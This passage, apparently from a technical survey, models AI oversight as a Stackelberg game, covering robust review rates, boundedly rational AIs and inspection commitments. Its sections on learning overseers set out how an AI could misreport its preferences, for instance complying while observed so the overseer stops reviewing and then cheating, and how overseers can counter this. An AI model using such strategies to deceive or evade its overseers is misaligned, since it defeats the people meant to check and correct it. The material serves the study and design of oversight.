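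### Planning for the worst near-best response

Gan and colleagues build such sacrifices into the solution. They assume that the AI may choose any action that costs it less than some amount δ compared with its best response, and that it picks whichever of these is worst for the overseer. The set of near-best responses is

BR_δ(x) = all actions a with u_A(x, a) > max over a′ of u_A(x, a′) − δ.

A *δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium* consists of a policy that maximises the overseer's payoff on this assumption, together with the AI's worst near-best response to it. The overseer's payoff is

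R(δ) = max over x of [ min over a in BR_δ(x) of u_O(x, a) ].

In the inspection game, cheating lowers the AI's expected payoff by 10p − 1 at a review rate of p. Cheating is a near-best response if 10p − 1 is less than δ, so the overseer needs a review rate of at least (1 + δ)/10 to rule it out.

| Loss the AI tolerates (δ) | Overseer's best review rate | Overseer's payoff in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
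| 0.01 | 10.1% | −0.101 |
| 0.1 | 11% | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 15% | −0.15 |
| 1 | 20% | −0.2 |
| 9 | 100% | −1 |
| More than 9 | 100% | −6 |

At a review rate of exactly (1 + δ)/10, the AI loses exactly δ by cheating, so the strict inequality in the definition excludes cheating. Because the inequality is strict, a δ-robust equilibrium exists in every finite game for every δ above zero. If the definition also allowed losses of exactly δ, the overseer would have to review slightly more often than (1 + δ)/10, and no rate would be best, just as no weak Stackelberg equilibrium exists in this game. An overseer that thinks the AI might accept a loss of exactly 0.5 should therefore plan for a δ slightly above 0.5.

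The tolerance δ can stand for several kinds of error. If the AI misjudges the review rate by up to two percentage points, it cheats only when the true rate is below 12%, which corresponds to a δ of 0.2. If the overseer's estimate of each AI payoff may be off by up to 0.05, the estimated difference between two payoffs may be off by up to 0.1, so δ is 0.1 and the overseer should review 11% of the work.

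R(δ) never rises as δ grows, and it always lies between H and the payoff the overseer can secure against an AI that might do anything. How quickly it falls depends on the inducibility gap Δ, the smallest margin across the AI's actions. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Gan and colleagues prove that

R(δ) ≥ H − δ/Δ whenever δ is less than Δ.

The proof uses the mixing argument again. The overseer puts weight δ/Δ on a policy that makes the AI prefer the wanted action by Δ, and the remaining weight on its optimal policy under favourable ties. The AI then prefers the wanted action by at least δ. So if Δ is positive, R(δ) approaches H as δ shrinks to zero. It may not when Δ is zero, as in the disclosure game, where H is 9 but R(δ) is 5 however small δ is.

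For the inspection game, the general bound is far too loose. With δ = 0.5, it allows a loss of half the overseer's payoff range, or 5 points, but the true loss is 0.05. One reason is that the bound uses Δ = 1, the margin for cheating, whereas the overseer wants compliance, which has a margin of 9. The bound also allows for the mixed-in policy giving the overseer its worst payoff, but reviewing everything lowers its payoff by only 1 if the AI complies. Using the compliance margin and this smaller reduction in the proof gives exactly 0.05.

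Gan and colleagues also show that R(δ) is continuous for δ below Δ but can jump at larger values. In the inspection game it jumps at δ = 9, where even reviewing with certainty no longer rules out cheating and the overseer's payoff falls from −1 to −6.

Neither simpler policy is a safe substitute for the robust one. For δ = 0.5, the overseer's worst-case payoff is −9.6 at the strong equilibrium's review rate of 10%, −1 if it reviews everything, and −0.15 at a rate of 15%. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both simpler policies fall short of the robust one by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

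But finding the robust policy is NP-hard, even if the overseer accepts a policy within 1/(2n) of the best, where n is the number of AI actions. It is hard because the overseer must decide which set of near-best responses to allow, and there are 2^n possible sets. An exact method that checks them all is practical only when n is small. Gan and colleagues also give an approximate method that works for any fixed error. Its running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. If δ is well below Δ, the overseer can avoid this computation by using the policy from the mixing argument, which loses at most δ/Δ.

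### If costly mistakes are rarer

The worst-case approach treats a loss just under δ as acceptable to the AI and a loss of δ as unacceptable. In a *quantal response* model, the AI is less likely to make a mistake the more payoff it would lose. In the most common version, the *logit* response, the AI chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(λu_A(x, a)), where λ measures how sensitive the AI is to its payoffs. At λ = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows its behavior approaches perfect best response.

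In the inspection game, the AI then cheats with probability

c(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(10p − 1))),

and the overseer's expected payoff is −p − c(p)(10 − 5p). At a review rate of 10%, the exponent is zero and the AI cheats half the time whatever λ is, so the overseer expects −4.85. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, prove the general version of this. As λ grows, the overseer's payoff from a fixed policy approaches its average over all the tied responses, not the payoff from the favourable one.

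The next table shows what happens at other rates for λ = 5.

| Review rate | Probability that the AI cheats | Overseer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | −4.85 |
| 10.1% | 49% | −4.73 |
| 11% | 38% | −3.68 |
| 15% | 7.6% | −0.85 |
| 20% | 0.67% | −0.260 |
| 22.2% | 0.22% | −0.242 |
| 25% | 0.06% | −0.255 |
| 30% | 0.005% | −0.300 |

Raising the review rate from 10% to 10.1% was enough for a perfect best-responder, but it hardly helps when the AI only nearly best-responds. The best rate is then about 22.2%, more than twice the critical rate of 10%. Setting the rate too low is much worse than setting it too high. A rate of 15% gives the overseer 0.61 less than the best rate does, while 30% gives only 0.06 less.

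The best rate is about 53% for λ = 1, 17% for λ = 10 and 12% for λ = 50, which gives the overseer payoffs of −0.63, −0.18 and −0.12. For large λ, cheating at the best rate leaves the AI worse off by close to ln(95λ)/λ, so the margin shrinks towards zero and the overseer's payoff approaches −0.1. Rahman and colleagues prove that the overseer's best payoff approaches H in this way in every finite single-move game where the overseer can get arbitrarily close to H using policies to which the AI has only one best response.

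Overestimating λ hurts the overseer more than underestimating it. If the overseer plans for λ = 5 but the AI's true sensitivity is 1, the AI cheats about 23% of the time and the overseer gets −2.25 instead of −0.63. If it plans for 1 and the true value is 5, it reviews 53% of the work and gets −0.53 instead of −0.24. Rahman and colleagues report that experiments with people in security games typically find values between 0.5 and 2, but an overseer can't just adopt these numbers, because λ depends on the units of the payoffs, and doubling all the AI's payoffs would halve it.

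A margin also helps prevent cheating only if the AI makes mistakes less often when it loses more by them. Suppose the AI complies when that is its best response, except that it cheats by mistake on a fixed share of its work whatever the review rate. Raising the review rate above 10% then catches more of these mistakes but prevents none. The extra reviews are worth the effort only if the AI cheats on more than a fifth of its work, the share at which the overseer was indifferent about reviewing in the game without commitment.

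A more erratic AI is not always worse for the overseer. Rahman and colleagues studied a defender who places decoys in a computer network. In their eight-node example, the defender's best payoff was −47.34 against a nearly random attacker (λ = 0.1) and fell to −51.19 at λ = 0.5. As λ increased further, it rose towards −48.94, the payoff against a perfect best-responder who breaks ties in the defender's favour. A random attacker does less damage because it often picks targets of little value. In the inspection game, by contrast, an AI that chooses at random cheats half the time, and the overseer's best payoff is −3.5, from reviewing everything.

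### If the AI learns the policy by watching

The AI may have no way to verify the policy the overseer announces, so it may rely on what it has seen the overseer do. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower that observes N of the leader's past actions, takes their frequencies as the leader's policy and best-responds to them.

Suppose the AI has watched 100 pieces of work and the overseer reviews exactly 10%. About 45% of the time, the AI sees nine reviews or fewer. It then concludes that the rate is below 10% and cheats, so the overseer's expected payoff is about −4.4. At 10.1%, the AI still cheats about 44% of the time. More observations don't help at the critical rate of 10%, because the AI's estimate is still about as likely to fall below 10% as above it. After 1,000 observations, the AI cheats about 48% of the time.

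If the overseer reviews work at a rate of 20%, an AI that has watched 100 pieces of work sees nine or fewer reviews only 0.23% of the time, and the overseer's expected payoff is −0.22. As N grows, the AI's estimates become more accurate and the overseer can reduce the margin. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that if the wanted action is inducible, the overseer can choose its margin so that its loss compared with H shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. In their simulations of random security games with five targets, the optimal policy under favourable ties did much worse than policies with a margin, even when N was very large.

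The AI needs more observations if the overseer has many actions, because it then has more probabilities to estimate. The overseer also loses more if its optimal policy lies in a narrow corner, where moving away from one boundary brings it closer to another. A pure policy avoids the estimation problem because every observation is the same. In a zero-sum game, the AI's misjudgement can only help the overseer.

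Muthukumar and Sahai find that an overseer rarely gains much by keeping the AI uncertain. With many observations, the overseer's best possible payoff exceeds H by at most an amount that also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

### Margins in game trees

In the earlier example of an AI that reports a software change or acts alone, reporting is worth 2 − r to the AI if the overseer rechecks reports with probability r, and acting alone is worth 1. To make reporting worth at least δ more than acting alone, the overseer can recheck with probability at most 1 − δ. Rechecking at that maximum lowers the overseer's payoff from 6 to 6 − 2δ. With δ = 0.1, it rechecks 90% of reports and gets 5.8.

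The margin needed depends on whether the AI tolerates a loss of δ at each node or over its whole plan. If the AI disputes the problems found in a recheck instead of correcting them, it loses half a point at that node. But if the overseer rechecks only one report in ten, planning to dispute every recheck lowers the AI's expected score by just 0.05. An AI that tolerates a loss of 0.1 over its whole plan could therefore dispute every time. To prevent this, the overseer needs a margin at that node of at least δ divided by the probability of reaching it.

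*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) instead assumes that the follower makes no mistakes but the leader knows only an interval for each of the follower's payoffs. The leader chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable payoffs within those intervals. The follower then best-responds to its true payoffs, settling any ties in the leader's favour. If each of the AI's payoffs in the software example could be 0.1 higher or lower, reporting might be worth as little as 1.9 − r and acting alone as much as 1.1. To be sure the AI reports, the overseer can then recheck at most 80% of reports, for a payoff of 5.6. An error of 0.1 in each payoff needs the same margin as a tolerated loss of 0.2, because reporting could be worth 0.1 less and acting alone 0.1 more.

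Kroer and colleagues compute these policies with a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Allowing for uncertainty barely increases the program's size, even in games with hidden information. They tested the method on a game with about 88,000 nodes, in which two patrols try to catch an intruder heading for one of three targets. The leader planned for intervals of various widths, where a width of 2 allows for errors of up to 1 in either direction. The researchers then changed the intruder's payoffs at the targets.

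| Width of the interval | Payoff the leader expects | Lowest payoff if the errors are at most 1 | Lowest payoff if the errors are at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.842 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0.758 | 0.616 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 40 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Without a margin, the leader's payoff could fall by almost half. A margin of width 4 prevented this but lowered the payoff the leader could expect by about a fifth. A margin that is too small can be worse than none. With a width of 2, the leader got 0.417 when the errors were larger than it had planned for, compared with 0.474 without a margin.

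Kroer and colleagues also consider a follower that looks only a few moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. Even a large margin may not influence such an AI if the punishment comes after the moves it considers. In a small poker game against a follower that looked one move ahead, widening the leader's intervals from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the leader's winnings only from 1.35 to 1.33, but widening the intervals to 1 cut its winnings to 0.25.

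### Is the margin worth the effort?

Planning for the worst can waste reviews. If the AI is a perfect best-responder, an overseer that reviews 22% of the work when 10.1% would have been enough does more than twice the reviewing for no benefit. The δ-robust model also assumes that the AI chooses the near-best response that harms the overseer most, which an AI that makes random mistakes won't reliably do.

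In the inspection game, the possible loss from cheating is so large that even a small doubt about whether the AI will comply justifies a margin. Raising the review rate from just above 10% to 15% lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.05 if the AI would have complied anyway, and raises it by about 9.5 if the increase turns cheating into compliance. The increase is therefore worthwhile if the chance that it prevents cheating exceeds 0.05/9.5, or about one in 190. By the same calculation, each further percentage point is worthwhile if it has at least about a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing cheating. The overseer would stop at a lower rate if undetected cheating did less harm or reviews took more effort.

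Rahman and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in their network example. They compared the policy that is optimal when ties break in the defender's favour with one designed for a logit attacker with λ = 2. On a network with 16 nodes, the first policy would give the defender −63.1 under favourable ties, but it left the attacker with nine equally attractive targets, some far worse for the defender than others. Against a logit attacker, the first policy yielded only about −80, while the second yielded −65.5. The researchers then scored the same vulnerabilities with a newer version of the rating system. The tied targets were now almost equally bad for the defender, and the second policy reduced a loss of about 77 by less than half a point. The value of the margin therefore depended on how much the defender's payoffs varied across the tied targets, which is the same gap that Bulinski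 and colleagues bound.

The second policy also did well against attackers it was not designed for. In a further test, it beat the first against 12 of 18 types of attacker, including one that settled near-ties against the defender. It did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24, against four types that always or usually chose the single target the first policy had predicted. The paper also reports gains of 46% to 175% across 25 other settings. These percentages are a poor guide to the size of the benefit, because they are hard to reconcile with the small gain under the newer ratings and because each setting rescales the payoffs.

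The choice between the two models depends on why the AI might depart from its best response. If it makes random errors and the overseer can estimate how often, the overseer can use a logit model and avoid preparing for an unlikely worst case. If the AI would knowingly give up a little payoff to harm the overseer, or has a small unmodelled reason to cheat, the δ-robust policy is safer. For that policy, the overseer needs to know only an upper limit on the loss the AI would accept. An overseer unsure of λ can also plan for several values at once. When Rahman and colleagues did this, the policy with the best average result and the one with the best worst-case result performed almost identically.

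The overseer can also reduce the margin it needs by raising the penalty for cheating. Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 cuts the critical rate to 1%, so a review rate of 1.5% is enough for an AI that tolerates a loss of 0.5. But this works only if the AI knows the review rate. If the rate is 1.5%, an AI that has watched 100 pieces of work has a 22% chance of having seen no reviews, in which case it would conclude that it can cheat safely. With the original penalty, a rate of 15% is also one and a half times the critical rate, but the AI misjudges it badly enough to cheat only about 5.5% of the time.

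## What if the overseer infers the AI's preferences from its behaviour?

A safety margin protects an overseer whose estimate of the AI's payoffs is slightly wrong. An overseer that doesn't know those payoffs at all has to learn them, for example by trying out policies and watching how the AI responds. An AI that realises this can respond as if it had different preferences, and the overseer will then choose a policy suited to those preferences instead of the AI's real ones.

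Suppose the overseer can supervise a task closely or lightly, and the AI can do the task or decline it.

| | AI does the task | AI declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer supervises closely** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.2 |
| **Overseer supervises lightly** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.2 |

An honest AI does the task as long as the overseer supervises it closely at most 80% of the time, because the task is then worth at least the 0.2 it would get from declining. An overseer that discovers this limit gets 0.8 and leaves the AI with 0.2. But suppose the AI declines whenever close supervision exceeds 10%, as if declining were worth 0.9 to it. The overseer then settles for 10% and gets 0.1, while the AI gets 0.9. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) uses a game of this form to show that a follower, here the AI, can multiply its payoff by any factor, since the true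 value of declining can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Researchers usually simplify the learning process to a single step in which the AI reports its payoffs, truthfully or not. They call an outcome "inducible" if the AI can bring it about with some false report. This differs from the earlier sense, in which an action is inducible if the overseer can make it the AI's only best response. The outcomes discussed below are *inducible by misreporting*.

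### How far the AI can push the overseer

The limit is the overseer's *maximin value*, the most it can secure against an AI that always does whatever is worst for the overseer:

M = max over x of [ min over a of u_O(x, a) ].

Birmpas and colleagues prove that in a single-move game, the AI can bring about a policy x\* together with its own action a\* if and only if u_O(x\*, a\*) ≥ M. The AI can't push the overseer below M, because the overseer could do better by switching to its maximin policy, whatever preferences the AI appeared to have. In the supervision example, M is 0 because the AI can always decline. The AI can therefore aim for constant light supervision, which gives the AI 1 and the overseer 0.

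To see how the AI reaches a target (x\*, a\*), let k be the other action that would hurt the overseer most at x\*. In the simpler of two cases, the AI acts as if its payoffs were

ũ_A(x, a) = −u_O(x, a) for every action a other than a\*,

ũ_A(x, a\*) = −u_O(x, k) + u_O(x\*, a\*) − u_O(x, a\*).

At x\*, the last two terms cancel, so a\* ties with k and is a best response. At any other policy, the AI chooses a\* only if this gives the overseer no more than the target does. Otherwise it chooses whichever remaining action is worst for the overseer. In the simple case, the overseer can't secure more than the target payoff against those remaining actions. If it can, the AI has to use a well-chosen subset of them as threats and rescale the difference between the last two terms. Birmpas and colleagues prove that a suitable choice exists whenever the target gives the overseer at least M, and that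 the AI can compute it in polynomial time.

In the supervision example, suppose the target is 10% close supervision. The false payoff is then 0 for declining the task and 0.1 minus the share of close supervision for doing it. The AI therefore declines when that share is above 10%, as before.

An overseer can look for pretence by checking whether the AI's responses fit any set of payoffs, and many patterns of response would fail this check. But Birmpas and colleagues show that the AI loses nothing by passing it, because the AI can obtain any outcome available through arbitrary responses by responding consistently with some set of false payoffs.

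In security games, such an AI can make learning worthless. Suppose an AI will commit a violation in one of two tasks, and the overseer can review only one. A missed violation gives the overseer −1 in either task, and gives the AI 3 in task 1 or 1 in task 2. A detected violation gives both players 0. Against an honest AI, the overseer reviews task 1 with probability 3/4 and task 2 with probability 1/4. The AI then expects 3/4 from either task, and if it breaks the tie by choosing task 1, the overseer expects −1/4. If the AI instead acts as if task 1 were also worth only 1, the overseer reviews each task half the time. The AI then commits its violation in task 1 and expects 3/2, while the overseer expects −1/2.

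An even split is also the overseer's maximin policy, which it could have worked out without observing the AI. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) give this example in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*. They prove that in every security game where a guard protects one target at a time, at least one of the attacker's best lies leads the defender to a maximin policy. If that policy gives every target some protection but none complete protection, all of the attacker's best lies do this.

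### Does the AI have to keep up the pretence?

These results assume that the AI keeps acting on its false preferences after the overseer has settled on a policy. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain even more by switching back to its true best response, but they set this possibility aside because the switch would alert the defender.

The inspection game shows how much that assumption matters. The overseer's maximin value there is −6, which it gets by reviewing everything while the AI cheats. The AI can't cheat consistently at a lower review rate, because the overseer would then get less than −6. A consistent pretence therefore never gives the AI more than the 0 it gets by being honest. But if the AI complies during the learning phase even when there are no reviews, as if cheating had no appeal, the overseer concludes that it needn't review at all. If the AI then starts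 cheating, it gets 1 each time and the overseer gets −10. Having stopped reviewing, the overseer has no direct way to notice the switch.

### False preferences in game trees

Chen and colleagues extend the theory to trees in which both players see every move. Let M_O(v) be the overseer's maximin value from node v onwards. It follows from working backwards through the tree, taking the highest value at each overseer node and the lowest at each AI node. If the overseer commits to a pure policy, an end point z is inducible by misreporting if and only if

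u_O(z) ≥ M_O(root).

In the example of an AI that either reports a software change or acts alone, the overseer can guarantee itself a payoff of 6 after a report and 0 after an unreported change, so its maximin value at the root is 0. Three end points give the overseer at least 0, and the AI prefers the approved report among them. The following false payoffs lead to that outcome.

| End point | Overseer's payoff | AI's true payoff | AI's false payoff |
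|---|---|---|---|
| Report, approve | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Report, recheck | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Act alone, roll back | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Act alone, leave in place | −5 | 4 | 5 |

The construction starts from the branch where the overseer's maximin value is lowest, which here is acting alone. In that branch, the AI's false payoffs are the overseer's payoffs with the sign reversed, so the AI seems sure of at least 0. The target gets a false payoff slightly above 0, and every other end point outside the branch gets one slightly below 0. If the overseer doesn't offer approval, the AI acts alone and the overseer gets at most 0. The overseer therefore approves reports and gets 4, although it would have got 6 from an honest AI that settled ties in the overseer's favour.

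The overseer's test for reaching an end point is much more demanding than the misreporting AI's, because it sets a condition at every AI node on the path rather than only at the root. The overseer could secure 6 by rechecking after a report, but this doesn't help it, because it commits before the game starts and expects that committing to recheck would make the AI act alone. The AI can also choose its false payoffs separately for each end point, whereas the overseer has to take the AI's apparent payoffs as given.

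### If the overseer can randomise

With the false payoffs in the table, an overseer that can randomise would recheck half of all reports. Reporting would then seem to be worth 0 to the AI, the same as a rollback, and the AI's true payoff would be only 1.5. To get 2, the AI has to act as if an approved report were also worth 0. Even occasional rechecks would then make the AI act alone, so the overseer approves every report.

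In general, the single condition at the root is no longer enough. Chen and colleagues consider realisable distributions over end points, meaning those in which the AI takes one branch at each of its nodes. The AI can induce such a distribution by misreporting if and only if the distribution passes the following test, starting at the root.

- At an overseer node, the overseer's expected payoff must be the same in every branch it uses and no lower than the node's maximin value. The rest of the distribution must also pass the test in each of those branches.
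- At an AI node, it is enough that the overseer's expected payoff is at least the lowest maximin value among the branches the AI does not take. If it is lower, the rest of the distribution must pass the test in the branch the AI does take.
- An end point always passes.

The condition on overseer nodes is needed because an overseer that did better in one branch than in another would shift all its probability to the better branch. The AI can prevent this only from one of its own nodes further up the tree, by seeming ready to take another branch in response. If that threat is strong enough, the AI node passes the test and the conditions further down no longer matter.

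The AI never needs a distribution over more than two end points. Each end point gives a pair of payoffs, which is a point in a plane, and a distribution's expected payoffs are a weighted average of these points. For any distribution, some mixture of at most two end points is always at least as good for both players, so switching to it can't break a condition that sets a minimum for the overseer's payoff. Where the overseer is indifferent between branches, the AI can aim for the branch it likes best. The AI can therefore find its best lie in polynomial time by checking pairs of end points.

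In the next example, the AI can hand a task back or take it on, and the overseer then decides how closely to supervise. The payoffs give the same results as an example by Chen and colleagues.

| AI's move | Overseer's response | Overseer's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands the task back | None | 2 | −1 |
| Takes the task | Supervises lightly | 1 | 2 |
| Takes the task | Supervises closely | 3 | 1 |

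An honest AI always takes the task, so the overseer always supervises closely and gets 3, while the AI gets 1. A dishonest AI can pretend that it would rather hand the task back unless supervision is light at least half the time. For example, it can act as if its payoffs were 0 for handing back, 1 for light supervision and −1 for close supervision. If the overseer supervises lightly with probability q, it gets 3 − 2q when the AI takes the task. At q = 1/2, the overseer gets 2 and the AI's true payoff is 1.5. The AI can't get light supervision more often than this, because the overseer would then prefer to let it hand the task back.

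If the overseer could commit only to pure policies, the AI could get no more than 1, because light supervision gives the overseer less than its maximin value of 2. Chen and colleagues prove that the AI always gets at least as much from its best lie when the overseer can randomise as when it can't. In this example, the overseer ends up one point worse off when it can randomise.

### When the overseer is the one who is indifferent

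The AI's payoff of 1.5 depends on a tie, this time in the overseer's payoffs. Under the false payoffs, the overseer gets 2 if it supervises lightly half the time and the AI takes the task. It also gets 2 if it always supervises closely and the AI hands the task back. If the overseer chooses to always supervise closely, an AI that keeps up the pretence has to hand the task back and gets −1.

Birmpas and colleagues call an outcome *strongly inducible* if some false report makes it the only equilibrium outcome, so the AI doesn't depend on how the overseer settles ties. (They still assume that the AI settles its own apparent ties in the overseer's favour, which is harmless because the AI controls that choice.) In the example, the AI can demand slightly less. If it reports false payoffs of 0.51 for light supervision and −0.49 for close supervision, it seems willing to take the task when supervision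 is light at least 49% of the time. The overseer then gets 2.02 from meeting this demand and 2 from refusing, so it strictly prefers to meet it, and the AI's true payoff is 1.49.

The AI can get 1.499 by asking for 49.9%, but it can't secure exactly 1.5, just as the overseer in the inspection game couldn't secure exactly −0.1. This time the AI gives up a little of its payoff so that the overseer has only one best policy.

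This adjustment can fail for the AI as well. If the overseer got 2 at every end point, no pretence by the AI could make the overseer strictly prefer one policy to another. In a single-move example by Birmpas and colleagues, the AI can get at most 1 if the overseer breaks ties in its favour, but it can guarantee only 0. Several overseer actions are equally good against the relevant AI action, so no false report leaves the overseer with a single best choice.

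Birmpas and colleagues prove that the AI can come as close as it likes to its best payoff if the overseer has only one best action for each AI action. Overseer payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range meet this condition with probability one. But as with ties on the AI's side, scoring results on a coarse scale can easily produce ties. Chen and colleagues show that, in trees, the AI can approach its best payoff whenever its best lie leads to a mixture of two end points that are worth different amounts to the overseer. The AI then only has to shift a little probability towards the end point the overseer prefers.

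### Committing to a response for each report

The overseer can protect itself by deciding in advance how it will use what it learns. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, the leader announces a menu that assigns a policy to each set of preferences, or *type*, that the follower might display. The leader also specifies which best response it expects from each type. The follower then chooses which type to imitate.

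In the example with two tasks, suppose the AI is either the type that values task 1 at 3 or a type that values both tasks at 1. The overseer announces that it will respond to the second type by splitting its reviews evenly and expecting the violation in task 2. It can make that type strictly prefer task 2 by lowering that task's review rate from 50% to 49%. An AI of the first type could still imitate the second, but it would have to choose task 2 and would get 0.51. It gets 3/4 by being honest, so it no longer gains from this lie.

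Sometimes the overseer has to break a tie against its own interest. *Imitative Follower Deception* describes a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who is equally likely to be either of two types. If the ranger ignores deception, one type imitates the other, and the ranger's average payoff is 0. Making the imitated type attack the area that is slightly worse for the ranger lowers the payoff against that type from 0 to −0.005, but it removes the other type's reason to lie and raises the average to 0.2475. A single policy for both types would give the ranger 0. The usual convention of breaking ties in favour of the leader, here the ranger, would have ruled out the better solution.

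A menu has to deal with every lie the AI might tell. If the overseer in the two-task example changed only its response to an AI that seems to value both tasks equally, the AI could act as if task 1 were worth 1.01. The overseer would review the tasks almost equally often and expect the violation in task 1, and the AI would get about 1.49. These papers therefore assume a finite list of possible types for their menus. *Imitative Follower Deception* also assumes that the leader knows how likely each type is.

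Even then, finding the best menu is hard. With n types, no polynomial-time method can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best possible payoff unless P = NP. The problem becomes manageable if the number of types is small and fixed, or if the leader may draw at random from several policies for each report and requires the menu to make honesty optimal for every type. Birmpas and colleagues expect the problem to be very challenging if the AI can imitate any preferences at all. Chen and colleagues leave countermeasures in game trees to future work.

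The problem is easier in security games, where Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm for a finite list of attacker types. The menu it produces always makes honesty optimal. They judge a menu by the lowest share of its honest-case payoff that the defender keeps against any type. They don't use the defender's lowest payoff because no menu can give the defender more than its maximin value against an attacker whose interests are directly opposed to its own. In their simulations with randomly generated types, ignoring deception reduced the defender's payoff very little. When they added the directly opposed type to the list, every other type could gain by imitating it, and the defender did far better with the best menu than by taking reports at face value.

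When the defender can't list the types, Gan and colleagues suggest choosing at random which of the tied responses to bring about, with higher probabilities for those the defender prefers. This makes no difference to an honest attacker, which values the tied responses equally, but a lying attacker can no longer be sure of getting the response it wants. In the two-task example, an AI that pretends to value both tasks equally would have to choose each task half the time, because the overseer is indifferent between them. It would get 1 instead of 3/2, which is still more than its honest payoff of 3/4. The method also leaves the overseer worse off against an honest AI, because the violation then sometimes occurs in task 2, where the overseer gets −3/4 instead of −1/4.

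An overseer could also try to hide its own payoffs, which the AI needs to know to work out its best lie. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and Gan, 2023) shows that this offers only limited protection. A follower can learn its best lie by displaying various false preferences and observing which policy the leader chooses in response to each, and the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game. An overseer that doesn't try to learn the AI's preferences avoids the problem, but it then has to use a policy that works for every AI it might face, which usually gives it a lower payoff.

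Deception doesn't always hurt the overseer. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an honest AI always defects and both players get 1. Suppose the AI acts as if mutual cooperation were worth 5 to it instead of 3. It then seems willing to cooperate only if the overseer is certain to cooperate too, so the overseer commits to cooperating and both get 3. This is also the AI's best lie. If it pretended to value mutual cooperation at 6, the overseer would cooperate only half the time, and the AI's true payoff would fall to 1.5.

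### Learning over many rounds

The models above leave out what the AI loses by acting against its true preferences while the overseer is learning. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) includes this loss. In its model, a leader and a follower interact for T rounds, and the follower's type is a single number that only the follower knows. The leader announces how it will estimate this number from noisy observations of the follower's actions, and how its incentives will depend on the estimate. The follower would like the leader to believe its type is a different number, so it may depart from its honest best response. A budget C limits the sum of its squared departures over all rounds.

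The leader's *regret* is its total loss compared with a leader that knows the follower's type and gets honest responses. Güçlü and colleagues prove that the lowest worst-case regret any learning rule can achieve grows like

max{ log T, min{C, T} }.

If the follower is honest, the leader's regret over T rounds grows only like log T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the leader keeps losing a fixed amount per round however long it learns. A better learning rule can't avoid this, because if a rule could tell two nearby types apart accurately, one of them would gain by imitating the other, and the rule would then estimate the wrong type.

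The leader can achieve this rate without knowing the follower's budget by using a simple rule based on the average of past observations. Under some other rules, a little manipulation even helps the leader. In one example, the leader's estimate averages only 46% of the true value when the follower is honest. The follower wants the estimate to be three times the true value, and with a very small budget it raises the estimate to about 48%. This slightly reduces the leader's regret, but a larger budget increases it again.

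Other recent work still assumes an honest follower. In *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025), the leader manipulates the follower's choice by offering it part of the leader's own payoff. Each response narrows down what the follower's preferences could be. The paper leaves to future work the case where the follower turns down acceptable offers to get better ones. The AI in the supervision example did this to raise its payoff from 0.2 to 0.9.

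## Do real overseers and AI systems fit the model?

The results so far assume that the overseer keeps to its policy, that the AI knows the policy, and that the AI does whatever gives it the highest payoff. Each assumption can fail while the others hold.

### Does the overseer keep to its policy?

Once a review policy makes the AI comply, the overseer is tempted to skip the reviews it promised. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies inspectors who can't commit, and opens with a case in which oversight eroded. To save costs, the US aviation regulator increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft from the early 2000s, and by 2018 Boeing certified nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation put much of the blame on "grossly insufficient oversight".

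An inspector who can't commit to a policy can't get full compliance in models with a single interaction, which is why the AI cheated a fifth of the time in the inspection game. Wagner and Knoepfle show that full compliance is possible if the relationship continues and lapses last for a while. In their model, an agent's effort affects whether it stays compliant, but its status changes only at random moments, and the inspector learns the status only by paying for an inspection. In the inspector's best equilibrium, inspections happen on dates the agent can predict. The agent reports any lapse, then pays a steady fine and faces no inspections until it is compliant again. The inspector carries out each inspection because the agent would notice a missed one and stop making an effort.

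Random inspections don't help this inspector, because when no inspection happens, the agent can't tell whether the inspector skipped it or the random draw didn't require one. But an inspector that can commit to random inspections spends less on them.

Predictable inspections work here because the agent can't count on repairing a lapse just before the inspector arrives. The same might be true of a flaw in a large software system that takes a long time to remove, but it isn't true of separate pieces of work, where an AI could comply on the pieces it knows the overseer will review and cheat on the rest.

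For separate pieces of work, the overseer can keep its reviews random but make a skipped review visible. Wagner and Knoepfle mention two arrangements that organisations use: separating the people who plan inspections from those who carry them out, and inspecting a sample while keeping records that the public can verify. Suppose the overseer in the inspection game reviews 10.1% of the work and afterwards publishes every draw and every review. If it skips a review, the AI stops believing in the commitment, and both sides play the equilibrium without commitment from then on. Skipping saves 1 in that round but lowers the overseer's expected payoff from −0.101 to −2 in every later round. If the overseer values each round at a fraction d of the one before, the total loss is 1.899 × d/(1 − d). This exceeds 1 when d is above about 0.35, so even a fairly short-sighted overseer would keep its commitment.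 This assumes that the AI learns of the skipped review, so an AI with no memory of earlier tasks would need access to the record.

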